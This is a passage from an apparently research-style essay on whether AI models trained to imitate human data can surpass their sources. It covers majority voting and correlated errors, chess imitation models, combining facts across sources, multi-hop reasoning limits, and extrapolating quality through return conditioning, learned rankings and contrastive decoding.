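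This kind of vote improves on a model's typical answer, but that doesn't mean it beats the people who wrote the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues' test outside chess has the same limitation. They found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately at lower temperatures, but they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training data.

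Voting can lower accuracy when a model's samples share the same error. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and took 64 samples for each. Compared with a single sample, choosing the most common answer lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time but one wrong answer 50% of the time, voting removes nearly all of its chance of being right. The right answer is the most common one on fewer questions, but the gains there can be large enough to outweigh the losses.

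Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to which questions to vote on. Even on the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, which was lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least.

Models that reason before answering may share errors more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the parameters unchanged. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more often identical in all ten comparisons across five tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 38% to 51%. The result was the same on questions that both modes often got wrong, which suggests the increase isn't only due to reasoning models' remaining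 errors being on harder questions.

Voting helped about equally with reasoning on or off. On the mathematics problems, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in each case. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike, but it also cut the share of questions that most samples got wrong from 37% to 14%.

Using several different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among repeated runs of one model can also fail to help. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of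 Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, compared with 78.5% for a single run, because the runs misread the same scenes in the same way.

### A stronger player or a more careful one

In a blog post about the chess experiment, Zhang and colleagues say ChessFormer 1000 plays like a "clean" 1500-rated player, one without the scattered mistakes of individuals. They took the idea from Maia, an earlier set of networks trained to imitate players in particular rating bands. The version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently reached a rating of about 1500. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing this version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players who average out each other's mistakes.

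The committee still makes the mistakes its members share. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. If the blunder is Maia's most probable move, a low temperature won't remove it. A real player rated 1500 has probably learned to avoid some blunders that are common among players rated 1000, while still making occasional careless ones. ChessFormer 1000 may reach a 1500 rating by avoiding the careless blunders while still repeating the common ones.

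Puzzles give some idea of what a vote leaves unchanged. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* tested three Maia networks on 20,552 Lichess puzzles. The networks trained on players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at puzzle ratings of 1336, 1362 and 1363. In most of the positions the author had looked at earlier, different versions of Maia chose the same move. Puzzle ratings aren't directly comparable with game ratings, but if voting turned each group into a more capable player, the 1900 network should have solved many more puzzles than the 1100 network. The gap may be small because much of the difference between the two groups is in how often they slip, and the vote removes those slips. It could also be small because hard puzzles require looking several moves ahead, and the networks had to answer without search.

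Besides preventing careless mistakes, the vote can let a model win in a way that hardly any of its sources would have managed. Suppose winning a game requires five good moves in a row, and that at each step 20% of players would find the good move and no more than 10% would choose any one wrong move. A typical player has about a one-in-3,000 chance of finding all five, while a model that always plays the most popular move finds them every time.

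The vote can also discard the best ideas in the data. If 5% of players find a brilliant move and 30% prefer an ordinary one, a low-temperature model never plays the brilliant move, although the strongest players in its data sometimes do. A move that no player would consider gets no votes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that denoising is no evidence that a model can produce solutions no human expert could devise.

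## Combining what different people know

People who don't know a subject can outvote the one person who does. A model avoids this if it learns to answer each question as a source who knows the subject would, which Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. In skill generalization, the model combines what different sources know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. For example, a model might be asked whether an export ban covers a new cipher. If a lawyer in the training data knew the answer, giving that answer is selection, but if only the lawyer knows the ban and only a cryptographer knows the cipher, a correct answer is generalization.

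Cunningham's 2023 essay, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already described both under the names specialization and interpolation. It also separates two standards for calling a model superhuman. The lower standard is to make smaller errors on average than the best single person, and the higher is to beat a panel in which the best member for each question answers it. Selection can meet the lower standard, but it can at best tie with the panel, because a panel member would have given each of its answers.

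### Answering as the person who knows

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other. On an exam with equal numbers of questions from each field, both average 55%. They write equal amounts, and each devotes a share $s$ of their writing to their own field. A model that imitates them perfectly at temperature 1 then scores

$$0.9s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.7s$$

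in both fields. If each writes 80% of their text in their own field, the model scores 76%, which is 21 points better than either of them. If they write equally about both fields, it scores 55%, the same as they do. And if they wrote only 30% of their text in their own field, it would score 41%. Even at 76%, the model knows less law than the lawyer.

Abreu and colleagues give a general condition for two sources, $a$ and $b$. The model can beat both only if

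$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[\,(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x)-g(b \mid x))\,\big] > 0.$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is the average reward of source $a$ on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote about $x$. The condition therefore requires sources to write more often about what they know. In the example, the two differences are 0.7 and 0.6 for legal questions and −0.7 and −0.6 for cryptography, so their product is 0.42 in both fields. If both people write equally often about both fields, the second difference is zero and the condition fails.

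Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. Suppose $a$ is right 90% of the time in both fields, $b$ is right 20% of the time in both, and $a$ writes 80% of everything. The expression is again 0.42, but the model scores 76%, below $a$'s 90%. To succeed, the model also needs each source to be better than the other at something.

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues reused the network of fictional facts from their denoising experiment. They divided it into 5,000 areas and gave each source its own areas of expertise, so that each source knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. A setting $\alpha$ controlled how closely sources kept to what they knew. At $\alpha = 1$, a source never wrote about an area it knew nothing about, and at $\alpha = 0.8$ it covered a fifth of the facts in such areas and got all of them wrong. With enough sources, the model answered almost every question correctly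 at both levels, and its accuracy rose with $\alpha$. The experiment seems to have generated each source's false facts separately, so some of this success may come from errors cancelling out, and sources with shared misconceptions would be a harder test.

Cunningham argues that language models work as well as they do because people tend to write about what they know. Most people who write at length about insects know something about them, so a model that predicts typical writing about insects sounds like an entomologist. For the same reason, it answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in October 2023 for some characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as though they were facts. Conspiracy theories and partisan politics may be similar, if the people who write most about them are the least accurate. Cunningham also suggests that fine-tuning on answers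 by paid raters has a drawback, because it moves the model towards people who aren't experts in most of what they write about.

Developers could correct for this if they knew who wrote what. *REALM* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that treats each annotator's label as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess. It estimates each annotator's expertise using only their identity, with no information about which labels are good. But much of the text on the web can't be reliably attributed to an author, and the assumption of random guessing doesn't fit misconceptions that many people share.

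### Questions that no source could answer

Cunningham uses a small algebra example to show how combining two people's knowledge can answer a question that neither could answer alone. Each answer is a sum of three unknown numbers, with a plus or minus sign in front of each. For example, suppose one person knows that $w_1+w_2+w_3=12$ and $w_1-w_2+w_3=6$, so they can work out that $w_2=3$. The other knows the same first sum and that $w_1+w_2-w_3=8$, so they can work out that $w_3=2$. Neither can calculate $w_1-w_2-w_3$, but a model that has learned from both can subtract $2w_2=6$ and $2w_3=4$ from 12 to get 2.

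The model in this example succeeds because it correctly assumes that answers are sums of this kind. When Cunningham wrote the essay, Cunningham had no clear real example of a question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could. The nearest candidates were tasks such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, or translating between two languages when no living person speaks both. Cunningham had found no confirmed example of such a translation.

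Abreu and colleagues designed a test to ensure that no single source knew the answers. Each source knew the facts in one area and wrote nothing false. The test questions had two steps. For example, a question might ask which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, when one source knew who wrote the film and another knew which award that person had won. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on data that included six million paragraphs of single facts. To teach the model the form of the question, they also included up to 80,000 two-step examples that one source could answer alone.

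| Method | Accuracy on questions no source could answer |
|---|---|
| Baseline that ignores the first step | 20% |
| Training on 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with more varied phrasing | 37% |
| Writing the intermediate answer first | over 60% |

The baseline picks the most common answer of the right type, such as the award that the most people have won. If the model guessed this well whenever it didn't combine the facts, then 34% accuracy means it combined them for only about 18% of questions, and 60% accuracy means it did so for about half. It knew nearly all the single facts, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. The gain from varied phrasing came from rewording the single facts, since rewording the two-step examples had no effect.

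Chain of thought helps because it splits the question into two, each of which some source could answer. The model first writes the screenwriter's name, which one source knew, and then names the award that person received, which another source knew. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection. No single source could have given the final answer, but the model reaches it by imitating a different source at each step.

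### Why models find it hard to combine facts silently

Abreu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better results without written steps. A model could memorize every two-step example, which takes one entry per example, or store each fact once and look up two in a row. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn to combine facts once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than some fixed number. The network held about 54,500 facts, and training used 80,000 two-step examples. Unless that fixed number is very large, the model should have learned to combine facts, but it mostly didn't.

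The likely problem is that a model can use a stored fact at the first step of a question but not always at the second. A transformer processes a question through its layers once, in order, so to work out who is married to the performer of "Imagine", earlier layers have to find John Lennon before later ones can find Yoko Ono. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in a small eight-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. When the model learned a single fact, the lower layers looked it up and the upper layers only turned the result into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers found the intermediate answer correctly, but the upper layers had never learned to look up the next fact from it. Writing the intermediate answer down avoids the problem because the lower layers then process it as new input.

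The network did succeed when the second fact had already been the second step in other training examples, even if the first fact had never been combined with another. This may explain Abreu and colleagues' partial success, because some of the facts in their test questions would have been second steps in one source's own examples.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary English. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a closest friend and an enemy. The models answered about 97% of questions about single facts, but almost none that required combining two facts, such as when somebody's closest friend was born. Adding combined facts about some of the people to the pretraining text raised accuracy on two-step questions about those people to as much as 76%.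 For everyone else it stayed at 1% or 2%, whichever of nine formats the researchers used. They conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method. In a separate test without the combined facts, increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

One proposed remedy passes the input through the same layers twice, so that facts stored in the lower layers are available again for the second step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that this worked on all their types of two-step question. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies usually train a model to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. Two versions of their looped design answered new two-step questions almost perfectly after answer-only training.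 When they trained the design to predict every token, its accuracy rose and then fell, although the model still retained both facts.

### Larger models and real facts

The same weakness appears in much larger models, though less consistently. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them by writing out the steps. When they had to answer without writing anything first, for example to name the city where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance.

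The models did better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt, and also when only one fact was new. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Its accuracy on these questions was about 20%. It could recall over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the older ones, so it would have scored around 64% if it had combined all the facts it could recall. Separate documents are the most relevant case for simulating someone who knows what many different people know, because a lawyer's knowledge and a cryptographer's rarely appear in the same document.

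Base models can have difficulty combining facts even when the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens and tested them on what may be the simplest two-step question. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. The largest transformers scored about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of this kind of reasoning from early in pretraining, since it can be hard to teach afterwards.

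Post-trained models vary widely in how well they combine facts they know. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. They counted only questions for which a model knew every date reliably and had answered each part correctly on its own. On questions that combined two facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still failed 12% of the time. DeepHermes-3, trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, failed 47% of the time, while a model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks never failed. These percentages come from only 17 to 25 questions per model. With about eight facts to combine, every model they could measure failed at least three-quarters of the time. Letting the models reason in writing cut failures to between a third and a fifth.

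Success on real facts can also be misleading. A model might correctly name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born because it has often seen her name near "United States". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues found signs that larger models have less need to write out their steps, but they say memorized answers could explain some of this. The experiments that rule out memory mostly used models far smaller than today's best, so they provide little evidence about how well the best models combine facts without writing out the steps.

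Letting the simulated expert reason in writing can help someone get expert work from a model. A base model continuing a polished article may not write out this reasoning by itself, because published articles usually leave out most of the author's working. To predict such an article, the model may have to state a conclusion before it has written the steps that lead to it.

### Discovering a new skill

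Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover skill discovery. In their network, every correct answer follows from individual facts that somebody knew, and the question specifies which two to combine. A researcher with an open problem usually has to find out which facts or methods are relevant. With 1,000 known techniques, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, so even a solution that uses only known techniques may be very hard to find. Sometimes the problem requires a technique that doesn't exist yet.

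Cunningham's essay suggests that a model trained on astronomical records might learn a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. As with the new disease in the earlier example, the model might use the cycle when it continued a record of observations, but not when it answered a question as an astronomer would. This would go beyond combining what people know, because the cycle would be in their observations but not in anyone's beliefs. The case is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear example in a language model.

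### Breadth and depth

A model can have an advantage over any individual because it draws on more fields. Suppose a problem requires three facts from unrelated fields, and one person in 1,000 knows each. If knowing one fact doesn't change the chance of knowing the others, only about eight people alive know all three, and they may never come across the problem. A model trained on all three fields has all the facts the problem requires.

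Breadth helps less when a problem requires a long argument within one field. If an argument has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the argument correctly 35% of the time. A specialist who gets 99% of the steps right succeeds 90% of the time. Knowing other fields helps close that gap only if one of them offers a shorter argument.

In Patel's March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, the mathematician similarly said that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth. He was agreeing with Patel's point that a model at any given level can work on every problem of that difficulty at once, which no mathematician could do. As evidence, Tao cited the roughly 1,100 problems posed by Paul Erdős, about 50 of which people had solved with help from AI. Almost all of the solved problems had attracted hardly any published work, and a typical solution combined an obscure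 technique with another known result. Systematic attempts succeeded on only 1% or 2% of problems. Tao said that existing methods can usually handle about 80% of a problem in a top-journal paper, but the rest requires a new technique, which he had not yet seen AI supply.

AI systems have since proved several famous open problems, so Tao's description of their limits is out of date. Those proofs don't show what breadth alone can achieve, because developers had also trained the systems on results. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares the change in views of intelligence to the Copernican revolution. Tao made the same comparison in the interview, saying that human intelligence is no longer at the centre and that other kinds have different strengths and weaknesses. On that view, it may be a mistake to ask whether a broad model is more or less capable than one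 exceptional person, since each can solve problems the other can't.

How far a model can get by combining what people know also depends on how much of human discovery is combining existing knowledge. Tao said that mathematicians now rarely solve a problem without relying on earlier work, and that they usually begin by trying methods that worked on similar problems. Darwin brought together many separate facts, and other people had already worked out small parts of the theory of evolution. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a commentary on the chess experiment, similarly describes language models as a way of extracting different kinds of human knowledge and making them more useful. It connects this to the political scientist Scott Page's work on how diverse groups make decisions.

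But some discoveries also require people to give up something they all believe. Tao's examples include the belief that objects naturally come to rest, which made a moving Earth seem absurd, and the belief that species never change. A model that combined what everyone knew before Darwin would have had much of the evidence for evolution, but nearly every naturalist in its training data would have said that species were fixed.

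## Turning a quality setting past the top of the data

A model could also go beyond the best human work by extending a trend. If it learns how work changes from poor to average to good, a user could ask it to continue that change past the best work in its data. Sutskever's argument depends on this extrapolation.

Researchers have tried to push models past the best examples in their data in three main ways. They have trained models on examples labelled with scores, then requested a score higher than any in the data. They have taught models to rank examples, then looked for something that would rank above the best one. They have also measured the difference between a weaker and a stronger model and exaggerated it.

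### Asking for six stars

Suppose a model trains on short stories, each rated from one to five stars, and a user then asks for six. The result depends on how the rating enters the network. If the ratings are separate labels, the network learns one vector for each, and nothing puts these vectors in order. A vector for six stars would still contain its random starting numbers, because no story has trained it, so the request would have no meaning to the model.

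*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes a dialogue model with labels like these. Its developers divided the scores of replies into bands, gave each band its own token, and requested the top band when they wanted a good reply. The top band represents the best replies in the data, and no token represents anything better.

On a numeric scale, the network could instead calculate the vector for a rating of $k$ stars as

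$$e_k = e_0 + k\,v,$$

where it learns $e_0$ and $v$ from all the stories. Six stars is then one more step in the direction that leads from one to five. The chess model Allie has a scale of this kind. For a rating of 3500, its formula gives 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one, an input the network never met in training.

Even if the network correctly extends the trends it learned, those trends may stop corresponding to quality. In this invented example, two features of the stories change steadily with their rating.

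| Rating | Spelling mistakes per page | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 8 | 12 |
| 3 stars | 4 | 18 |
| 5 stars | 0 | 24 |
| 6 stars (requested) | −2 | 27 |
| 10 stars (requested) | −10 | 39 |

The trend in spelling ends at five stars, because a story can't have fewer than zero mistakes. Sentences can keep getting longer. Readers might like an average of 27 words slightly more than 24, but an average of 39 would probably tire them. If a six-star story would need something that none of the stories has, such as a new kind of plot, there is no trend to extend.

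### Image models outside their training range

Image models could test numeric settings more cleanly than stories could, because software can measure whether a circle has the requested size. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise, on simple pictures with numeric labels. They then requested values outside the training range.

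| Setting | Values in training | Values requested outside the range | Accuracy on training values | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 100% | 51.5% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | At least 4 pixels further out | 100% | 29.7% |
| Angle of an arrow | 45° to 315° | All other whole degrees | 100% | 68.0% |
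| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 100% | 52.5% |

The models learned something about size that extended past their training data. A model that always drew the nearest training size would have scored only 7.1% outside the training range. All three runs usually drew acceptable circles up to a radius of 24 pixels, but none did from 27 pixels on, where the circles began to look square.

Performance inside the training range was a poor guide to performance outside it. Sethi and colleagues trained ten arrow models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Inside the range, every model had an average error between 0.24° and 0.37°. Outside it, four models had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 40° and drew X-shaped blobs when asked for angles near 0°.

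Language models usually receive a score as text, which may make extrapolation harder. Sethi and colleagues tested a small image model by replacing its numeric input for size with a sentence stating the number, encoded by a separate text model. Accuracy on the training sizes stayed at 100%, but it fell from 96.8% to 13.3% on sizes between the training values and to zero outside their range. The model seems to have treated the sentences as separate labels. This was a single run, and a large language model has seen numbers in many more contexts than the small image model had.

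An extreme request can also make a model worse at things it normally gets right. One model learned size, position, shape and colour together. When asked for a position outside the training range, it drew the correct shape only 32% of the time, compared with 100% for positions inside the range, even though the shapes were familiar. A request for a six-star plot might similarly make the prose worse.

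*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method meant to make language models more reliable on unfamiliar text. Software picks some of the words so far and inserts synonyms for them at random places. The model predicts the next token from this altered text, both in training and in use. The idea comes from regression, where adding noise to an input can reveal what happens just outside the data. If the recorded inputs go up to 5 and noise can raise them by 1 before they take effect, some outputs show the effect of an input of 6.

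Cen and colleagues prove that their method can extrapolate under certain conditions, and they report better predictions on text outside the training data and competitive ones within it. However, they use "extrapolation" to mean predicting what follows unfamiliar text. The method might help a model respond sensibly to an unusual request for a six-star story, but that wouldn't make the model able to write one.

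### Requesting a higher score

The best-known model that works from requested scores is a game player. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer on recordings of other programs playing games and controlling simulated robots. At each step, the training sequence gives the points still to come in that recording, then the current situation, then the action the program took:

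$$(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots), \qquad \hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, and $\hat{R}_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end, called the return. The model learns to predict the action from the situation and the return. To use the model, someone chooses a target return, and software subtracts each reward from the target as the model earns it. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 10, the model next receives a target of 90.

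Asking a model for a high score can produce much better play than the average recording in its data. In one game, the player has to pick up a key and later use it to open a door. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time, but a model trained on 1,000 random games succeeded 71.8% of the time when asked to succeed. About 30 of those games had presumably succeeded by luck, and a model trained to copy only the successful games did nearly as well, at 69.9%. Asking for a high score therefore mostly led the model to imitate the successful games already in the data.

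The robot tasks gave a similar result. Requesting a high return scored 56.1 on average, and copying the best tenth of the data scored 56.7. With less data, the low-scoring examples were more useful. In the Atari game Breakout, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 267.5, while the best of the copying models averaged 138.9.

Chen and colleagues also found that in another Atari game, Seaquest, they could request returns higher than the best in the dataset, which they took as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But the model scored only 2.5 in the main Seaquest test, on the same scale, where random play scores 0. The best examples must have been weak too, so passing them is little evidence that a model could pass the best human players.

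Asking for an impossible score has since become normal practice. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that the initial target is generally higher than the maximum theoretical return. No player could reach such a target, so it serves only to push the model towards the best play it can produce.

### Why a higher request can fail

Return conditioning has a precise limit, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive from Bayes' rule. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be how often the sources took action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $g$ be the requested return. With unlimited data, the model chooses action $a$ with probability

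$$P(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

The fraction raises the probability of actions that led to the return $g$ more often than the sources' actions usually did. If no source ever achieved $g$, the top and bottom are both zero and the formula is undefined. A real network will still produce an action, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain that action when the requested return is far above those in the data.

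A model can also do badly when asked for a score that appears in the data, if people got that score by luck. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.9 points, while a gamble earns 1 point a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Everyone in the data who scored 1 had gambled, so a model asked for a score of 1 always gambles and averages 0.1. Similarly, a chess model asked to play like the winners of beginners' games might set traps that work only against beginners.

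Good returns can also be too rare to learn from. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the number of recordings a model needs grows as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For a task with 20 steps, that is 10 billion recordings. They conclude that the quality of the best complete recordings limits this method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes Decision Transformer as a form of imitation limited by its dataset.

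More recent work has found a way to score higher than the best complete recording. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three recordings that score 80, 81 and 75. When asked for a score of 81, a model repeats the same action three times, as the best recording does. Taking that action once and then switching to another recorded action would score higher.

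Their method therefore sets the requested return at every step to the highest future return that any recording achieved from the current situation. Liu and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as the ordinary method when the model estimates those returns correctly. It can outperform every complete recording by joining good parts of several. This resembles skill generalization, but each action still comes from the data.

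*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) tested whether a model could find a good action that was missing from its data. Decision Transformer had limited success. Methods that also learned to estimate an action's value, and adjusted the action to raise that value, could choose actions the data didn't contain.

### Learning what makes one example better than another

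People can often tell which of two stories is better even if they couldn't write either, and a model can learn this kind of judgement separately from the ability to produce good work. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did this with Atari games. For each game, they ranked 12 demonstrations from worst to best and trained a network to give points to each moment of play, with the game's own score hidden. If $\hat{J}_i$ and $\hat{J}_j$ are the total points for two demonstrations, the network treats the probability that $j$ is better as

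$$P(j \text{ better than } i) = \frac{e^{\hat{J}_j}}{e^{\hat{J}_i}+e^{\hat{J}_j}}.$$

Training makes this probability high whenever $j$ ranks above $i$. A second program then practised each game for 50 million frames, using reinforcement learning to maximize the points the network gave it. It beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table shows the actual game scores for five of them.

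| Game | Best demonstration | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The failures show what can happen when a learned measure of quality stops matching the real one. In Pong, the program learned to prolong games without winning or losing by much. In Hero it scored nothing, which Brown and colleagues attribute to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity.

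The success in Q*bert is also hard to interpret. The program learned to score repeatedly by making an enemy jump off the edge, a trick that none of the demonstrations showed. But the network's points matched real scores poorly in this game, so the trick came more from the program's practice than from an accurate idea of good play. The best demonstrations were also easy to beat, because they came from programs that were only partly trained. When Brown and colleagues used demonstrations by human novices instead, the method beat the best of them in three out of five games.

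A model can also use a learned ranking without practising. Chan, Madani and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation*, built GENhance, which converts a text or protein into a vector and back. They trained it so that one number in the vector tracks the quality they want. To improve an example, GENhance increases that number slightly, converts the vector back into a text or protein, and ranks many such results to find the best.

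Chan and colleagues fine-tuned GENhance on 4,934 movie reviews, none of them positive. A separate classifier still rated 87.7% of its 1,000 top-ranked outputs as positive and 21.4% as strongly positive. But they had built GENhance from T5, a language model whose pretraining text must have included plenty of praise. A simpler T5-based system, which just generated many reviews and kept those it ranked highest, also produced positive reviews 65.1% of the time. Much of GENhance's success therefore probably came from eliciting what T5 had already learned.

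Making reviews more positive also didn't necessarily make them better written. One of GENhance's improved reviews includes the phrase "you will laugh very well and laugh so much". Human judges found GENhance's reviews about as positive as mildly positive reviews written by people, but preferred the human reviews for fluency.

The protein results are better evidence that a model can go beyond its training data. Chan and colleagues trained GENhance on 250,000 variants of a human protein, using the program FoldX to estimate how stable each one was. According to FoldX, 77 of GENhance's 100 top-ranked designs were more stable than the best variant in training, compared with 3 for the simpler system. GENhance may have combined helpful mutations from different variants. These stabilities are estimates, and laboratory measurements could differ.

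A model can learn to make small improvements repeatedly instead of making one change. *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement* (Padmakumar et al., 2023) trained a model on pairs of sequences, one slightly better than the other, then had it repeatedly edit its own output. The paper reported better results than earlier methods on review sentiment and protein design.

Small edits keep each step close to something the model has seen, but errors can still build up. If an edit raises quality by one point 70% of the time and lowers it by one point 30% of the time, the average gain is 0.4 points. As the text becomes less familiar to the model, the success rate may fall, and once it drops below 50%, each edit makes the text worse on average. Someone therefore has to measure quality along the way to know when to stop.

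### Exaggerating the difference between two models

If a stronger model differs from a weaker one mainly in ways that make it better, increasing the difference might improve it further. One method does this with the probabilities the two models give to each possible output $y$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{strong}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(y)}{p_{\text{weak}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

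Dong and colleagues used the same calculation to make a struggling student struggle more, but with two prompts instead of two models. For example, suppose the stronger chess model assigns probabilities of 69.9% to an ordinary move, 30% to a good move and 0.1% to a strange move, while the weaker model assigns them 94.999%, 5% and 0.001%.

| Value of $\alpha$ | Ordinary move | Good move | Strange move |
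|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 21% | 75% | 4% |
| 2 | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 6% | 94% |

A moderate push makes the good move the most likely, which a low temperature alone would not do. A larger push makes the strange move the most likely, because its probability differs by a factor of 100 between the models. The strange move could be brilliant, but it's more likely to be a mistake, because models estimate such tiny probabilities badly.

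*Contrastive Decoding* (Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by excluding tokens that have a low probability under the stronger model. A typical rule drops any token less than a tenth as probable as that model's top token, which would remove the strange move here. The rule prevents many bad outputs, but it also limits every choice to tokens that were already fairly probable under the stronger model.

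In Dong and colleagues' experiment, a large push made even the good student much worse at mathematics. Sethi and colleagues found a similar pattern with guidance, which exaggerates the difference between an image model's predictions with and without the requested size. In the one model they tested, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 4 increased the largest reliable radius from 22 to 24 pixels. At scales of 10 and above, accuracy outside the training range stayed below 10%.

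Developers can also extend a difference between the parameters of two models:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{strong}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{strong}} - \theta_{\text{weak}}).$$

*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng et al., 2024) applied this to a model before and after training on human preferences. It reports that a model trained for only 20% of the usual steps could outperform the fully trained one after this adjustment, which requires no further training.

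A one-parameter example shows how this can help or hurt. Suppose a model's error is the square of its distance from the best setting. The weaker model is 2 units away, so its error is 4, and the stronger one is 1 unit away on the same side, so its error is 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the new model lands on the best setting and its error is zero. With $\alpha = 2$, it overshoots and its error is 1, the same as the stronger model's. With $\alpha = 3$, its error is 4, the same as the weaker model's. Real models have billions of parameters, so the best setting can lie in a somewhat different direction, and even the best value of $\alpha$ may miss it.

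Karvonen's skill vector could overshoot too. All these methods need some measure of real quality to choose how far to push, and the data has no examples above the ability ceiling to calibrate against.

### New ability or the model's existing best

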